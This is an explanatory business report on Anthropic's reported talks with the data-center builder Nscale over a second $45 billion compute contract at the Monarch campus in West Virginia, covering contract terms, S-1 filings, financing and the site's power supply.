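# Anthropic's October 2026 talks with Nscale on a second $45 billion computing deal

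## The two companies and how AI computing is rented

On 19 October 2026, Bloomberg News reported that Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude AI models, was negotiating to rent about $45 billion of computing capacity from Nscale, a London company that builds data centers for AI. The capacity would fill a second building at Nscale's planned Monarch campus in West Virginia, according to KSL's *Anthropic, Nscale in talks for new $45 billion AI cloud computing deal*, a Reuters account of the Bloomberg story. Anthropic had already agreed in August to rent capacity at the campus for a similar sum.

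Data centers are usually measured by the electricity they can draw, since power limits how many chips they can run. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. The second Monarch building would have 460 MW, about fifteen times as much as the Norwegian site that Nscale was operating a year earlier. That site ran on 30 MW of hydroelectric power, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nscale inks 200,000-GPU data center contract with Microsoft* (2025).

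### Anthropic

Anthropic uses computing to train models and to serve users. Training a new model takes thousands of chips working for weeks or months on large amounts of text and other data. Chips must then run the finished model each time someone sends Claude a question or a coding task. Anthropic can plan its training runs, but demand from users is harder to predict and has grown very fast lately, with revenue up 1,300% to $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026.

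That revenue figure comes from Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Kahn also reported that over the same six months, Anthropic's costs were $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for computing and infrastructure for research and future models. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave a total computing cost of $5.6 billion for the second quarter alone. The two sets of figures probably count different things, because together they would mean that Anthropic's computing bill fell between the first quarter and the second while its revenue more than doubled. On either count, serving customers made up less than half of the cost.

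Anthropic rents most of this computing, mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Between May and October 2026, it added a series of deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Claude runs on several makes of chip, and Anthropic has spent years on software that assigns work to different chips and suppliers. Forlini noted that this keeps costs down and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier.

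Anthropic still has reason to seek other suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell AI products of their own, and they are also investors in Anthropic and customers for its models. Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first, and could learn about its business from the capacity it orders. These risks are a plausible motive for dealing with a company like Nscale, whose main business is renting out chips. They also help explain Anthropic Direct, a programme under which Anthropic began signing leases around the end of September 2026. Forlini described the programme as Anthropic setting up its own data centers, but outside partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic pays rent. All this renting has left Anthropic with roughly $800 billion in future computing commitments, according to Mowshowitz (2026)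 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

Most of what outsiders know about either company's finances comes from its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Nscale filed its S-1 on 18 September 2026 and left the number of shares and the price blank, to fill in with later amendments. Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October. A company is legally responsible for what it states in an S-1, so the filing is better evidence than an anonymous account of negotiations.

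### Nscale

Nscale has operated under its present name only since May 2024, according to the S-1 filing cited in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026). It grew out of Arkon Energy, a Melbourne cryptocurrency mining company, and its founder, Josh Payne, once worked in coal mining, according to The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*. The move from crypto mining to AI computing makes sense because both businesses depend on finding cheap electricity and filling buildings with specialized computers.

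In March Nscale (2026) announced that it had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $14.6 billion, in a round led by the Norwegian investment company Aker and the firm 8090 Industries. In the same announcement, Nscale called itself a "hyperscaler", a word that usually refers to companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. A lobbying firm that registered Nscale as a client with the Clerk of the House of Representatives in Washington called it a "Neocloud company", which fits better. A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. A general cloud provider such as Amazon also rents out chips, but it sells storage, databases and many other services too, and can pay for new buildings out of its profits.

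Nscale has much more computing capacity under contract than in operation. *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026) reports five working sites in Ireland, Norway and Portugal, four of them in buildings that Nscale shares with other organizations, and 11 further projects besides Monarch. Nscale had installed 25,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) and put its total of "active and contracted" GPUs at 461,000. In the first half of 2026, it lost more than $1 billion on revenue of $140.6 million.

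Microsoft and Anthropic account for roughly 85% of Nscale's expected business, and one of them also supplies the other. By Rijo's account, Nscale's contracts with the two companies were worth up to $88.4 billion by September 2026, out of a total of $103.4 billion. Microsoft came first, with an agreement in October 2025 for about 200,000 GPUs in four data centers, which press reports valued at up to $24 billion.

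Nvidia makes the chips that Nscale rents out and also owns part of Nscale, including a class of non-voting shares that no one else will hold after the IPO. *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) reported that Nvidia had committed $2 billion of the more than $3 billion in convertible financing that Nscale agreed in September. Some of that money may well return to Nvidia as payment for chips. But Nscale has cautioned investors that Nvidia has no duty to give it early access to new products, better prices or priority over other customers.

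Convertible financing is money lent or invested on terms that let it turn into shares later. It appeals to companies that need cash quickly, because they receive the money before anyone has to agree on what the shares are worth. In October 2025, for example, Nscale raised $433 million from Nvidia, Dell, Nokia and others in exchange for a promise of shares at a later date (Nscale, 2025). It then counted that sum as part of its $2 billion funding round in March 2026.

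### How a neocloud works

A neocloud first needs land and power, and power is usually harder to get. In Britain, Microsoft pulled out of a deal to anchor one of Nscale's flagship data centers after delays in the power connection pushed the expected supply date into the 2030s. Some neoclouds lease a site that already has electricity. For Monarch, Nscale bought the campus's developer, AIPCorp, and took on its staff. It plans to generate the electricity on site.

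Next it signs a customer. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* reported that Anthropic agreed in the August contract to rent about 460 MW at Monarch for six years. A customer this large is an "anchor", a single tenant whose rent can justify building the site.

After signing the contract, the neocloud seeks loans. Lenders expect to be repaid mainly because the customer has promised to pay the neocloud, so the customer's financial strength matters to them almost as much as the neocloud's. Nscale's recent loans serve different purposes, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO*: one backed by GPUs pays for hardware, another finances a single data center project at Narvik in Norway, and a revolving credit facility, which works rather like a company overdraft, provides cash wherever the building programme needs it. Selling shares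 raises money that the company never has to repay, but leaves its existing owners with a smaller stake.

The neocloud then spends the money on chips, the building, power equipment, cooling and the network that joins the chips together. Much of this work has to overlap, because the neocloud earns nothing from a finished hall without chips or from chips in a warehouse. The plan for Monarch is to use Vera Rubin, Nvidia's new generation of AI systems.

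The rent begins only after this. According to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026), Nscale's collections from Anthropic under the August contract depend on delivering the capacity and keeping it available, and one of the agreements requires Anthropic to accept a block of capacity before it owes anything for it. A large building can go live block by block, so payments may start before the last chips are installed. Even so, the neocloud bears interest and construction costs for a long time with little income, and delays extend that period. Its profit is the rent minus the cost of electricity, staff, interest and the declining value of the chips.

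A customer may commit billions of dollars to a data center before it is built, partly because lenders want to see a tenant first. Without one, a company of Nscale's size would struggle to borrow enough for construction.

Anthropic also has a reason to sign before buildings are finished, because a rival may reserve them all if it waits. In its S-1, Anthropic described the market for computing as "intensely competitive". Some of the capacity it has already signed for will not start until between 2028 and 2031. Signing this early is risky because Anthropic has to guess years ahead how much its customers will use Claude, and many of them can cut their use with little or no notice.

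### What the contracts promise

The headline figure for a deal like this is its contract value, meaning all the payments expected over the contract's life if both sides perform it in full. The August contract is worth up to about $44.6 billion over six years, or an average of up to about $7.4 billion a year. Nscale earns that revenue only as it provides the service, and receives the cash only when Anthropic pays. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO* made the same point about Nscale's whole order book, which consists of multi-year commitments, not completed sales.

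A contract protects the seller much more if it is take-or-pay, meaning that the customer must pay for delivered capacity whether or not it uses it. A tenant that rents 100 MW and uses only 60 still pays for 100. CoreWeave, a larger neocloud, has a $6.3 billion take-or-pay agreement, which the research firm Sacra regards as protection against a downturn. Kahn reported that Anthropic must likewise pay much of what it has promised its cloud suppliers, however little its models are used. But take-or-pay covers only capacity that the seller has delivered, so it does not protect a lender if the building is late.

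A right of first refusal lets its holder take an offer before the seller may accept another buyer, but doesn't oblige the holder to take it. Anthropic reportedly has such a right over the expected third building at Monarch. If another company wanted the space, Nscale would have to offer it to Anthropic first, and Anthropic could decline and owe nothing. The right therefore adds nothing to contract value, though it may deter other tenants because Anthropic could still claim the building while they negotiate for it.

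### The four stages of a deal

News stories tend to use "deal" for anything from a conversation to a working data center. That range covers four stages worth distinguishing, and Nscale has projects at each.

| Stage | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | The two sides are negotiating and either can walk away | The proposed second deal with Anthropic |
| Signed contract | Both sides have bound themselves, subject to conditions | The August contract with Anthropic |
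| Financed project | Lenders or investors have committed the money to build | The Narvik project in Norway, which has a financing of its own |
| Running capacity | The chips work, and the customer uses them and pays | The 25,000 GPUs at Nscale's existing sites |

The gap between the second stage and the fourth is currently very large. In its amended S-1 of 12 November 2026, Nscale reported $105.8 billion of active and signed contracts, of which about $6.4 billion, or 6%, were active. The total had risen by only $2.4 billion since the end of August, far too little to include a new $45 billion contract, so the second Anthropic deal was almost certainly still unsigned on 12 November.

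The August contract has passed the second stage but had not reached the third when Nscale first filed its S-1. Nscale said in that filing that it had no binding commitments for the financing it expected to need to fulfill the contract. Nvidia has since discussed guaranteeing billions of dollars of debt for a 460 MW data center that Anthropic plans to use, apparently the first Monarch building, according to The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider's $45 Billion Anthropic Project*. Nvidia had not signed the guarantee when the article was published. A lender might well commit if Nvidia signs, but until one does, Nscale has a signed contract and cannot yet pay for the building.

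## What was reported in October 2026 and what has followed

Nearly everything publicly known about the proposed second deal comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, Reuters and CNBC around 19 October 2026. They said the two companies were in talks, the earliest of the four stages. Figures that Nscale published in November give some idea of how far those talks had progressed.

### Three newsrooms and their sources

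Bloomberg first reported the talks on Monday 19 October, citing people familiar with the negotiations. Reuters summarized the story that afternoon. In the version carried by KSL, Reuters attributed every term of the deal to Bloomberg and said it "could not independently verify the report". Sites running the Reuters story were then relying on Bloomberg's sources.

Reuters then updated its story to cite its own source, "a person familiar with the matter" who spoke to the agency that Monday, as quoted in Slashdot's *Nscale, Anthropic In Talks For New $45 Billion AI Cloud Deal* (2026). This person gave the same price, building, power capacity and chips as Bloomberg's sources. CNBC also cited someone familiar with the talks for the price and power capacity, according to EconoTimes.

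The talks very likely took place, since three newsrooms each cited their own sources. The figures are less certain, because the same person may have spoken to all three newsrooms, or several people may have read the figures off the same draft. It is also unclear from the reports whether the sources were on Nscale's side, on Anthropic's or somewhere else, such as at a bank. Nscale was preparing to sell shares at the time, and the prospect of a second Anthropic contract would have made them more attractive. Someone who wanted the share sale to succeed had a reason to talk to reporters, and perhaps to make the deal sound closer than it was.

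Three days after Anthropic and Nscale signed the August contract, *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that Anthropic would pay $45 billion. That was within 1% of the sum in Nscale's S-1, which is a maximum that depends on delivery. If that report is any guide, the $45 billion reported in October may well be about right too, and come with similar conditions.

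Neither company immediately responded to Reuters. Anthropic declined to comment to CNBC, which had also contacted Nscale. By the evening of 20 October, neither company had announced a second agreement. Little can be inferred from this, because both companies were preparing IPOs and US securities rules limit what a company can say publicly around a share sale.

The news came out at a bad time for companies that borrow to build AI data centers. In the previous week, CoreWeave's shares had slumped over its $50 billion of debt, and AI stocks had fallen around the world. Over the month to 20 October, CoreWeave fell 28% and Nebius, another neocloud, fell 27%. Bloomberg also reported on 19 October that a group of investors had urged Anthropic to lower the valuation it was seeking in its IPO. Anthropic and Nscale therefore had some reason to delay a large new commitment or make it smaller. But Anthropic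 still needed computing capacity, and had said earlier in the year that growing use of Claude was straining its infrastructure.

### The reported terms

The newsrooms reported five terms between them, and some have more support than others.

| Reported term | Who reported it |
|---|---|
| A price of about $45 billion | Bloomberg, Reuters and CNBC |
| A second building at the Monarch campus | Bloomberg and Reuters; CNBC described a data center at the site of the companies' earlier project |
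| 460 MW of power capacity | Bloomberg, Reuters and CNBC |
| Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems | Bloomberg and Reuters |
| A right of first refusal on the expected third building | Bloomberg |

Reuters hedged the price in both versions of its story, writing that the deal "could be worth about $45 billion". In the first version, it also cited Bloomberg's warning that the talks were continuing and the details could change, so even the best-supported terms in the table were still open to negotiation.

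Apart from the right of first refusal, the terms closely match those of the August contract. The most likely explanation is that the two sides started from that contract and proposed to repeat it next door. Doing so would save time, since the lawyers and engineers have already settled most of the difficult questions. The $45 billion may therefore be only the August price carried over, before any bargaining about the second building.

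The right of first refusal is the least certain of the five terms, and accounts of the Bloomberg story differ on whether Anthropic already holds it. Reuters wrote that Anthropic "has" the right. Kommersant's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian account of the same story, says the new agreement would give Anthropic priority access to the third building. Anthropic would keep the right even if the talks failed under Reuters' wording, but under Kommersant's the right is still being negotiated.

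Both readings are plausible. Reuters was summarizing an English story in English, while Kommersant was translating it, and a translator could easily turn "has" into "would have". But it would be slightly odd for Anthropic to have obtained a right over the third building in August while leaving the second open. An option on the third makes more sense as a reward for taking the second. The August contract may also have given Anthropic first refusal on both remaining buildings, and the October talks may have begun when it decided to use that right on the second. Reuters' version is probably slightly safer to rely on.

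### What the reports left out

None of the reports gave the length of the proposed contract. If it ran for six years, like the August contract, which had nearly the same headline figure, Anthropic would pay an average of $7.5 billion a year. Over four years, it would pay more than $11 billion a year, which would be a much heavier burden for Anthropic and a much better price for Nscale.

The reporting also gives no start date. Capelouto reported in August that Nscale was aiming to bring Monarch online in 2027. A second building would presumably open after the first, but the gap could be a few months or a few years. Anthropic has already signed for capacity elsewhere that begins as late as 2031, so a late start would not be unusual, but it would make the deal less useful for easing the company's current computing shortage.

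The reports gave a total price but not how the companies had calculated it. Nscale has said its take-or-pay contracts set prices for several years at a time, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026). The $45 billion is therefore probably a fixed rate multiplied by the full capacity and term. But a rate can be fixed for the chips and still vary with the cost of electricity, and the reports didn't cover who would pay if Nvidia's systems or the power plant cost more than expected.

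The reports also did not cover how either side could end the contract. Large contracts of this kind normally set delivery deadlines and let the customer claim a discount or leave if the supplier misses them badly. They can also be conditional on the supplier raising the money to build. Such terms would matter a lot here because Nscale had not yet secured financing for even the first building. If Anthropic could cancel when a building was late, lenders would be less certain of repayment and would probably charge more. Without that right, Anthropic might have to wait for capacity it had planned to use and not be free to replace it.

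### Why the two deals do not make $90 billion

Adding $45 billion to the $44.6 billion of the August contract gives $89.6 billion. The $44.6 billion is the most Anthropic could pay under agreements it has signed, while the $45 billion is an estimate from unnamed people of what it might agree to pay under a contract that did not yet exist. If the talks had collapsed on 20 October, Anthropic would have owed nothing for the second building.

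Anthropic has one signed contract with Nscale, agreed in August and worth up to $44.6 billion, and the October story concerns talks about another of about the same size. *Nscale, Anthropic Talks Point to Second $45bn Compute Deal* (Holloway, 2026) reports that the new deal would add to the existing one, not replace it. The October story is also easy to mistake for a late report of the August contract because the price, power capacity and campus are all nearly the same.

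The deals are so similar that it is also hard to tell which building Nvidia's possible debt guarantee would cover. The Information described a 460 MW data center in a $45 billion project, which fits either one. The first building is the better guess, because it has a signed customer and Nscale needs to finance it sooner. If the guarantee was meant for the second, Nscale was already arranging financing for it before Anthropic had signed, and the talks were further along than they appeared from the October reports.

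### The deal's status since October

The best evidence on whether Anthropic has signed is the total contract value (TCV) that Nscale reports and updates in its S-1. EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026) gives the figures for 31 August, and Dina gives those for the end of 2025 and for the amendment of 12 November. Subtracting the active contracts from the total leaves those that Nscale has signed but not yet begun to serve. A new contract for an unbuilt data center would be counted among these.

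| Date | Active contracts | Active and signed contracts | Signed but not yet active |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $0.5 billion | $38.0 billion | $37.5 billion |
| 31 August 2026 | $2.6 billion | $103.4 billion | $100.8 billion |
| 12 November 2026 | $6.4 billion | $105.8 billion | $99.4 billion |

A new contract can enter these figures within days. Anthropic and Nscale signed the August contract on the 25th, and Nscale included it in the total for 31 August. That contract accounts for about two-thirds of the increase since the end of 2025. A second contract of the same size would have raised the November total to around $148 billion. Instead, the value of contracts signed but not yet active fell by $1.4 billion, probably because some existing customers' capacity came into service.

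The $2.4 billion rise in the total since August probably doesn't include a second Anthropic contract. Because the rise is a net change, Nscale could in theory have added a $45 billion contract and lost others worth $42.6 billion over the same period. Some loss is conceivable, since Microsoft pulled out of a British data center project in the autumn. But on Rijo's figures, all of Microsoft's contracts with Nscale were worth up to about $43.8 billion in September, so Nscale would have had to lose nearly all of Microsoft's business to offset a second Anthropic deal. That loss would have been much bigger news than the deal itself.

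The November amendment also suggests that the deal had not been signed. Nscale still valued its agreement with Anthropic at up to about $44.6 billion, the same figure as in September, and a signed deal for the second building should have roughly doubled it. A company selling shares to the public also has to tell investors about its most important contracts, and Nscale would have had good reason to publicize this one.

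The same reasoning cannot show whether the talks were going well. Companies can spend months on a contract of this size, so the fact that the $45 billion deal is still unsigned after three and a half weeks is not evidence of trouble. The totals would also be the same whether the talks are continuing or have quietly ended, since neither would add anything to them.

Nvidia's position has become less certain since its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, the day Nscale filed the amendment. Dina cited a report in The Information that venture investors and founders expected his departure to slow Nvidia's dealmaking, and that deals at Nscale depended on Nvidia keeping up its pace. A slowdown could affect the second building more than the first, because Nvidia has less to lose by holding back from a project with no signed customer. Without Nvidia's support, Nscale might find it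 harder to promise Anthropic a delivery date.

The proposed second deal was still unsigned on the evidence up to mid-November, but the contract totals stop at 12 November, so it could have been signed between then and 6 December. Nscale's November amendment still did not give a price range or number of shares, so at least one more amendment should follow before its IPO. If Anthropic signs for the second building before then, the contract total should rise to around $150 billion.

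## The August contract for the first building

The August contract is the best available evidence of what a contract for the second Monarch building might look like. This is an inference from how closely the terms reported in October match those of the August contract. That contract is signed, but the project was not yet financed when Nscale filed its S-1.

### Microsoft and Google pass on Monarch

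Microsoft was the campus's prospective tenant before Anthropic. On 17 March 2026, Nscale (2026) announced that it was buying Monarch and that Microsoft had signed a non-binding letter of intent to rent up to 1.35 GW of computing capacity there. The letter did not oblige either company to complete the deal, although Nscale advertised a collaboration "to Deliver 1.35GW" of Nvidia systems in the headline of its press release.

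Microsoft withdrew in the summer, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale's $45bn AI compute contract*. Capelouto reported in August that Google had also been in talks with Nscale and passed. Both companies are among the world's most experienced data center operators, and both considered renting from Nscale before Anthropic did, so their decisions are a warning about the project. The warning is only mild because both build their own data centers and can be choosier than Anthropic.

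Microsoft was still an Nscale customer. Its remaining contracts run to 2033, according to Li, in *AI数据中心"新贵"Nscale IPO*, a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting on Nscale's S-1. Li also reported that OpenAI dropped plans in April to develop sites with Nscale in Norway and Britain. Microsoft then took over the Norwegian project, and Google planned to replace OpenAI in the British one. Demand for computing has been strong enough that Nscale could replace a prospective tenant within months.

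Microsoft's letter probably covered the whole first phase of the campus. That phase has three buildings, which at 460 MW each would total 1.38 GW, almost exactly the amount in the letter. Anthropic has since rented the first building and entered talks on the second, and Bloomberg reported a right of first refusal on the third. If Anthropic takes all three, it will have roughly the capacity that Microsoft gave up.

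Microsoft and Nscale had signed the letter and announced it publicly, but Microsoft still withdrew within a few months. Anthropic and Nscale had not gone that far in their talks on the second building by late October.

### How the contract became public

Anthropic and Nscale signed the contract on 25 August, and the news was public by the next day. Bloomberg reported it first, according to w.media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 45 billion AI compute deal with Nscale*. Reuters named Anthropic as the customer, citing one person familiar with the matter. CNBC's sources gave the deal's length, size and starting date. ITPro's *Reports: Anthropic signs $45bn cloud computing deal with Nscale* says those sources worked at the companies. An Nscale spokesperson told ITPro that they could not confirm the details.

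The first on-the-record confirmation came on the evening of 26 August, when the Norwegian investment company Aker (2026) announced that Nscale had signed a contract worth around $45 billion to provide AI computing at Monarch. Aker called the customer "undisclosed". Nscale is Aker's second-largest holding, so a contract of this size could move Aker's share price, and Aker published the news as a regulatory announcement. Data Centre Review therefore treated the contract as certain and Anthropic's part in it as likely but unconfirmed.

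Nscale (2026) confirmed the customer three weeks later, on 18 September, when it announced that it had filed its S-1, in which it named Anthropic. The unnamed sources had been right, but this only weakly supports the October reports. In August the sources were describing a contract that the companies had already signed, whereas in October they were describing a negotiation, which could change within a week even if their account was accurate.

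Aker would probably announce a second contract before the next update to Nscale's contract totals. It reported the August contract about a day after the signing, and another $45 billion contract would presumably matter just as much to its shareholders. An Aker announcement would also be stronger evidence than another anonymous report.

### The terms and where they come from

Nscale disclosed some of the main terms in its S-1, while others reached the public through reporters' sources.

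| Term | Reported detail | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Four agreements, signed on 25 August | Nscale's disclosures, reported by EconoTimes |
| Maximum payments | About $44.6 billion | Nscale's S-1 |
| Length | Six years | Unnamed sources cited by Reuters and CNBC |
| Size | About 460 MW | Unnamed sources cited by Reuters and CNBC |
| First capacity | Late 2027 | Unnamed sources cited by CNBC |

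If the first chips start running at the end of 2027, six years of service would last until about the end of 2033. According to Li, Nscale expects the first 2 GW at Monarch to begin operating in 2028, so Anthropic's building would have to be among the first parts of the campus to open. A delay of even a few months would push its start into 2028.

The "up to" before $44.6 billion matters more than the small gap between that figure and Aker's $45 billion. A maximum is a poor forecast of what Nscale will receive, because most problems with a data center would lower the total and very few could raise it.

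The contract consists of four agreements, and the reason for the split could affect how much protection each side has. Each agreement might cover a separate part of the building, so Anthropic could cancel one and keep the rest. Or one might set the general terms, with Anthropic ordering specific amounts of capacity under the other three. In that case, a serious failure under one agreement might well put all four at risk.

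Anthropic described extensive obligations to Nscale in its own S-1, according to *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale* (Resvoll, 2026), an article on a Norwegian technology site. Nscale presents the August contract to investors as money it may collect, while Anthropic presents it as money it may have to pay, so the two companies could report different totals for it. A supplier counts everything it would receive if the project went well, but a customer often counts only the payments it could not avoid by cancelling.

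Both companies can still revise what they have published. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the information in it "is not complete and may be changed".

### When Anthropic has to pay

Anthropic's obligation to pay Nscale the $44.6 billion depends on delivery, availability and, under one of the four agreements, acceptance of each block of capacity, EconoTimes reported, citing Nscale's S-1.

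Acceptance usually begins with the supplier, which installs the racks, connects the power, cooling and network, and runs the chips at full load for several days to find faulty parts. The customer then runs its own tests. For a company that trains large models, an important test is whether thousands of chips can work together on one job, since a single bad connection can stall all of them. If the block passes, the customer accepts it and the rent begins. Otherwise the supplier makes repairs and both sides test again.

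Acceptance testing could take a while at Monarch, because Vera Rubin is a new generation of equipment and early installations tend to have more faults. Nscale would be paying for the chips during the tests but receiving no rent for that block. Suppliers therefore usually ask for a time limit, after which a block counts as accepted unless the customer has reported a specific fault. Without a limit, a customer that no longer wanted the capacity could delay payment by prolonging its tests.

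EconoTimes mentioned acceptance for only one of the four agreements. The other three may tie payment to something else, such as a delivery date, or may cover services that Nscale does not hand over in blocks. The acceptance rule therefore may not protect Anthropic across the entire $44.6 billion.

Availability matters once the rent has begun. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the contract required a block to work 99% of the time. Nscale could have about seven hours of downtime in a 30-day month. If the block worked only 95% of the time, it would be down for 36 hours, and Anthropic would normally get some of that month's rent back. Nscale plans to generate the electricity on site, so a fault at the power plant could both interrupt the service and reduce the rent.

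The August contract is probably take-or-pay, though neither EconoTimes nor Li described it that way. Nscale does use take-or-pay contracts, and it would struggle to borrow against a building whose only tenant could pay less whenever demand for Claude fell. The conditions on delivery and availability are compatible with take-or-pay because they deal with whether Nscale has provided working chips, not whether Anthropic uses them.

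### When Anthropic can leave

The contract may end early if Nscale misses specified milestones or fails to meet strict standards for continuous supply, according to Li. Anthropic would rely on the milestones mainly during construction, and on the supply standards once the chips are running.

Milestones for an unbuilt data center usually follow construction: finishing the building, connecting the power, and delivering the first and last chips. They can also include a deadline for the supplier to raise the money. A customer has good reason to ask for this deadline, so that if the supplier can't get a loan, the customer finds out within the first few months instead of after two years of waiting.

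A financing deadline would be the most pressing milestone for Nscale, which had no binding commitments for the money when it filed its S-1. Li did not say whether the contract contains one, or give dates for any of the milestones. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic could leave if Nscale failed to borrow the money, or would have to wait until the lack of money delayed construction.

Contracts of this kind often give a supplier that misses a date a "cure period", a set time to fix the problem before the customer can cancel. The length of that period could matter more to lenders than the milestone itself. If it were a month, Anthropic could leave soon after a missed milestone, but if it were a year, Nscale could be very late and still keep its tenant.

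Both reported grounds for ending the contract involve a failure by Nscale. Anthropic probably cannot cancel just because it needs less computing, since few lenders would finance a building on those terms.

Anthropic has a much looser agreement with SpaceX for almost the same amount of money. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, but either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Anthropic is therefore committed to only about three months of payments at any time, or $3.75 billion.

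The difference makes sense because SpaceX began supplying capacity the month it disclosed the deal and could find another customer for working chips if Anthropic left. Nscale has to borrow for a building that does not exist yet, and lenders will want to know that the tenant cannot leave on three months' notice. The August contract is therefore probably a firmer commitment than the SpaceX agreement, provided that Nscale delivers. Anthropic owes little of the large sum it has promised until then.

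### If half the building is a year late

Suppose Nscale delivers half of the first building, 230 MW, at the end of 2027 as planned and the other half one year late, and Anthropic accepts each half at once. If the $44.6 billion is spread evenly over the building and the six years, the full building would cost Anthropic about $7.4 billion a year, and each half about $3.7 billion.

If Nscale had delivered only half the capacity, the reported terms indicate that Anthropic would pay rent only on that half in the first year. Nscale would then collect at most $3.7 billion in 2028 instead of $7.4 billion, while still paying interest and construction costs on the unfinished half. It could collect even less, because customers sometimes pay reduced fees while a supplier is still adding capacity, as Anthropic did in the first two months of its agreement with SpaceX.

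Neither EconoTimes nor Li reported the details that determine what happens to the other $3.7 billion. If the six years for each half start on the day Anthropic accepts that half, Nscale still gets the money, but later. If both halves end on the same date, Nscale loses it. Anthropic might also have the right to cancel the late half or the whole contract.

| What happens after the delay | Most that Anthropic would pay in total |
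|---|---|
| Each half runs for six years from its own start | $44.6 billion |
| Both halves end on the original date | $40.9 billion |
| Anthropic cancels the late half and keeps the other | $22.3 billion |
| Anthropic cancels everything after the first year | $3.7 billion |

All four results are consistent with a contract worth "up to about $44.6 billion". The delay costs Nscale at most 8% of the contract, while a cancellation could cost it half or nearly all. The rules on cancelling therefore matter far more to anyone lending to Nscale than the rules on late rent.

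Anthropic might not want to cancel. If computing were still scarce at the end of 2028, it would probably prefer a late building to none, and might threaten to leave to get a lower price. If computing had become cheap by then, Anthropic would be more likely to use the delay to get out of an expensive contract, at a time when Nscale would have the most trouble finding another tenant.

The delay would also hurt Anthropic. It could use the first 230 MW to serve customers, since that work divides easily among many groups of chips. But large training runs are harder to divide, and one planned for all 460 MW might not be able to run on half of that. Anthropic might then have to rent computing power elsewhere at short notice, probably at a higher price. Construction contracts often include compensation for such losses, but it rarely covers them fully.

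### What might change in a second contract

Anthropic was in a strong position when it negotiated the August contract. Nscale had bought a campus and lost Microsoft as its intended tenant, and it was preparing to sell shares. It had sent regulators a confidential draft of its S-1 in February and revised versions in May, June and August, according to Rijo. A $45 billion customer was therefore worth a lot to Nscale, which may be one reason it accepted strict milestones and supply standards.

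Anthropic probably still had more bargaining power than Nscale in October, so the terms for a second building may well be at least as strict as those for the first. Nscale could have negotiated harder over the second building because it had a tenant for the first. But it still needed to finance the first, and investors were growing nervous about companies that borrow heavily to build data centers.

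The biggest change would probably concern the link between the two buildings. They would stand on the same campus and depend on the same company, much of the same equipment and perhaps the same power plant, so whatever delayed the first could easily delay the second. Anthropic would have good reason to ask for the right to leave the second contract if the first building were badly late. But Nscale's lenders would want each building financed and judged separately, so that trouble at one could not let Anthropic leave the other.

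## The Monarch campus and its power supply

The two Anthropic buildings would share a campus that was still mostly earthworks in September 2026. Nscale's site manager, Jason Bechtle, said that month that crews were continuing civil work and would soon start on the data center buildings, according to Jenkins (2026), in *Monarch Compute Campus to go vertical soon*. Neither building was close to running, and only the first had a signed contract, with the second still in talks.

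### From hydrogen to natural gas

Monarch lies beside the Ohio River, north of the town of Point Pleasant. The Houston company Fidelis New Energy announced it in August 2023 as a 1 GW data center that would run on hydrogen, according to Cleanview's *Monarch Compute Campus*. Fidelis planned to make the hydrogen from natural gas and renewable energy, capture the carbon dioxide, and send some of it to greenhouses along with the waste heat, according to Battelle's *West Virginia Will Be Home To New Hydrogen Project* (2023). Nscale now plans to burn natural gas at the site instead, which is much simpler but gives up the original promise of net-zero power.

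In March, Nscale agreed to buy the developer American Intelligence & Power Corporation, or AIPCorp (Nscale, 2026). AIPCorp's sponsors were Fidelis and 8090 Industries. 8090 also co-led Nscale's funding round that month, so it had an interest in both the buyer and the seller. Its investment is therefore weak evidence that outsiders thought Monarch was a good purchase.

The campus covers up to 2,250 acres, or about nine square kilometres. Ross (2026) reports in *Point Pleasant data center* that the first phase has three H-shaped buildings, one of them on the runway of the former Mason County Airport. The campus could eventually expand beyond 8 GW, according to Nscale's *Monarch Compute Campus West Virginia*, but that figure is only an ambition. Nscale's air permit application covers only the first phase.

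### When the buildings are due

In April, Nscale's power chief, Dan Shapiro, said the first phase should be operating early in 2027 (Ross, 2026, *Construction 'weeks away,' Mason County data center operational in early 2027*). By August, the expected opening had moved to late 2027, according to the Norwegian article *Nscale bygger gigantdatasenter i USA med eget gasskraftverk for 640 mrd* (Sævold, 2026). Shapiro may have meant a smaller milestone, such as the first few engines. If not, the schedule slipped by most of a year in about four months.

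These dates are for the start of the campus, not for each building. The best clue to when the second building will open is the delivery date for the power equipment. Nscale said in March that Caterpillar, the US engine maker, would supply 2 GW of gas generators by the first half of 2028. That is roughly what all three buildings need, so the second building might open then if everything goes to plan.

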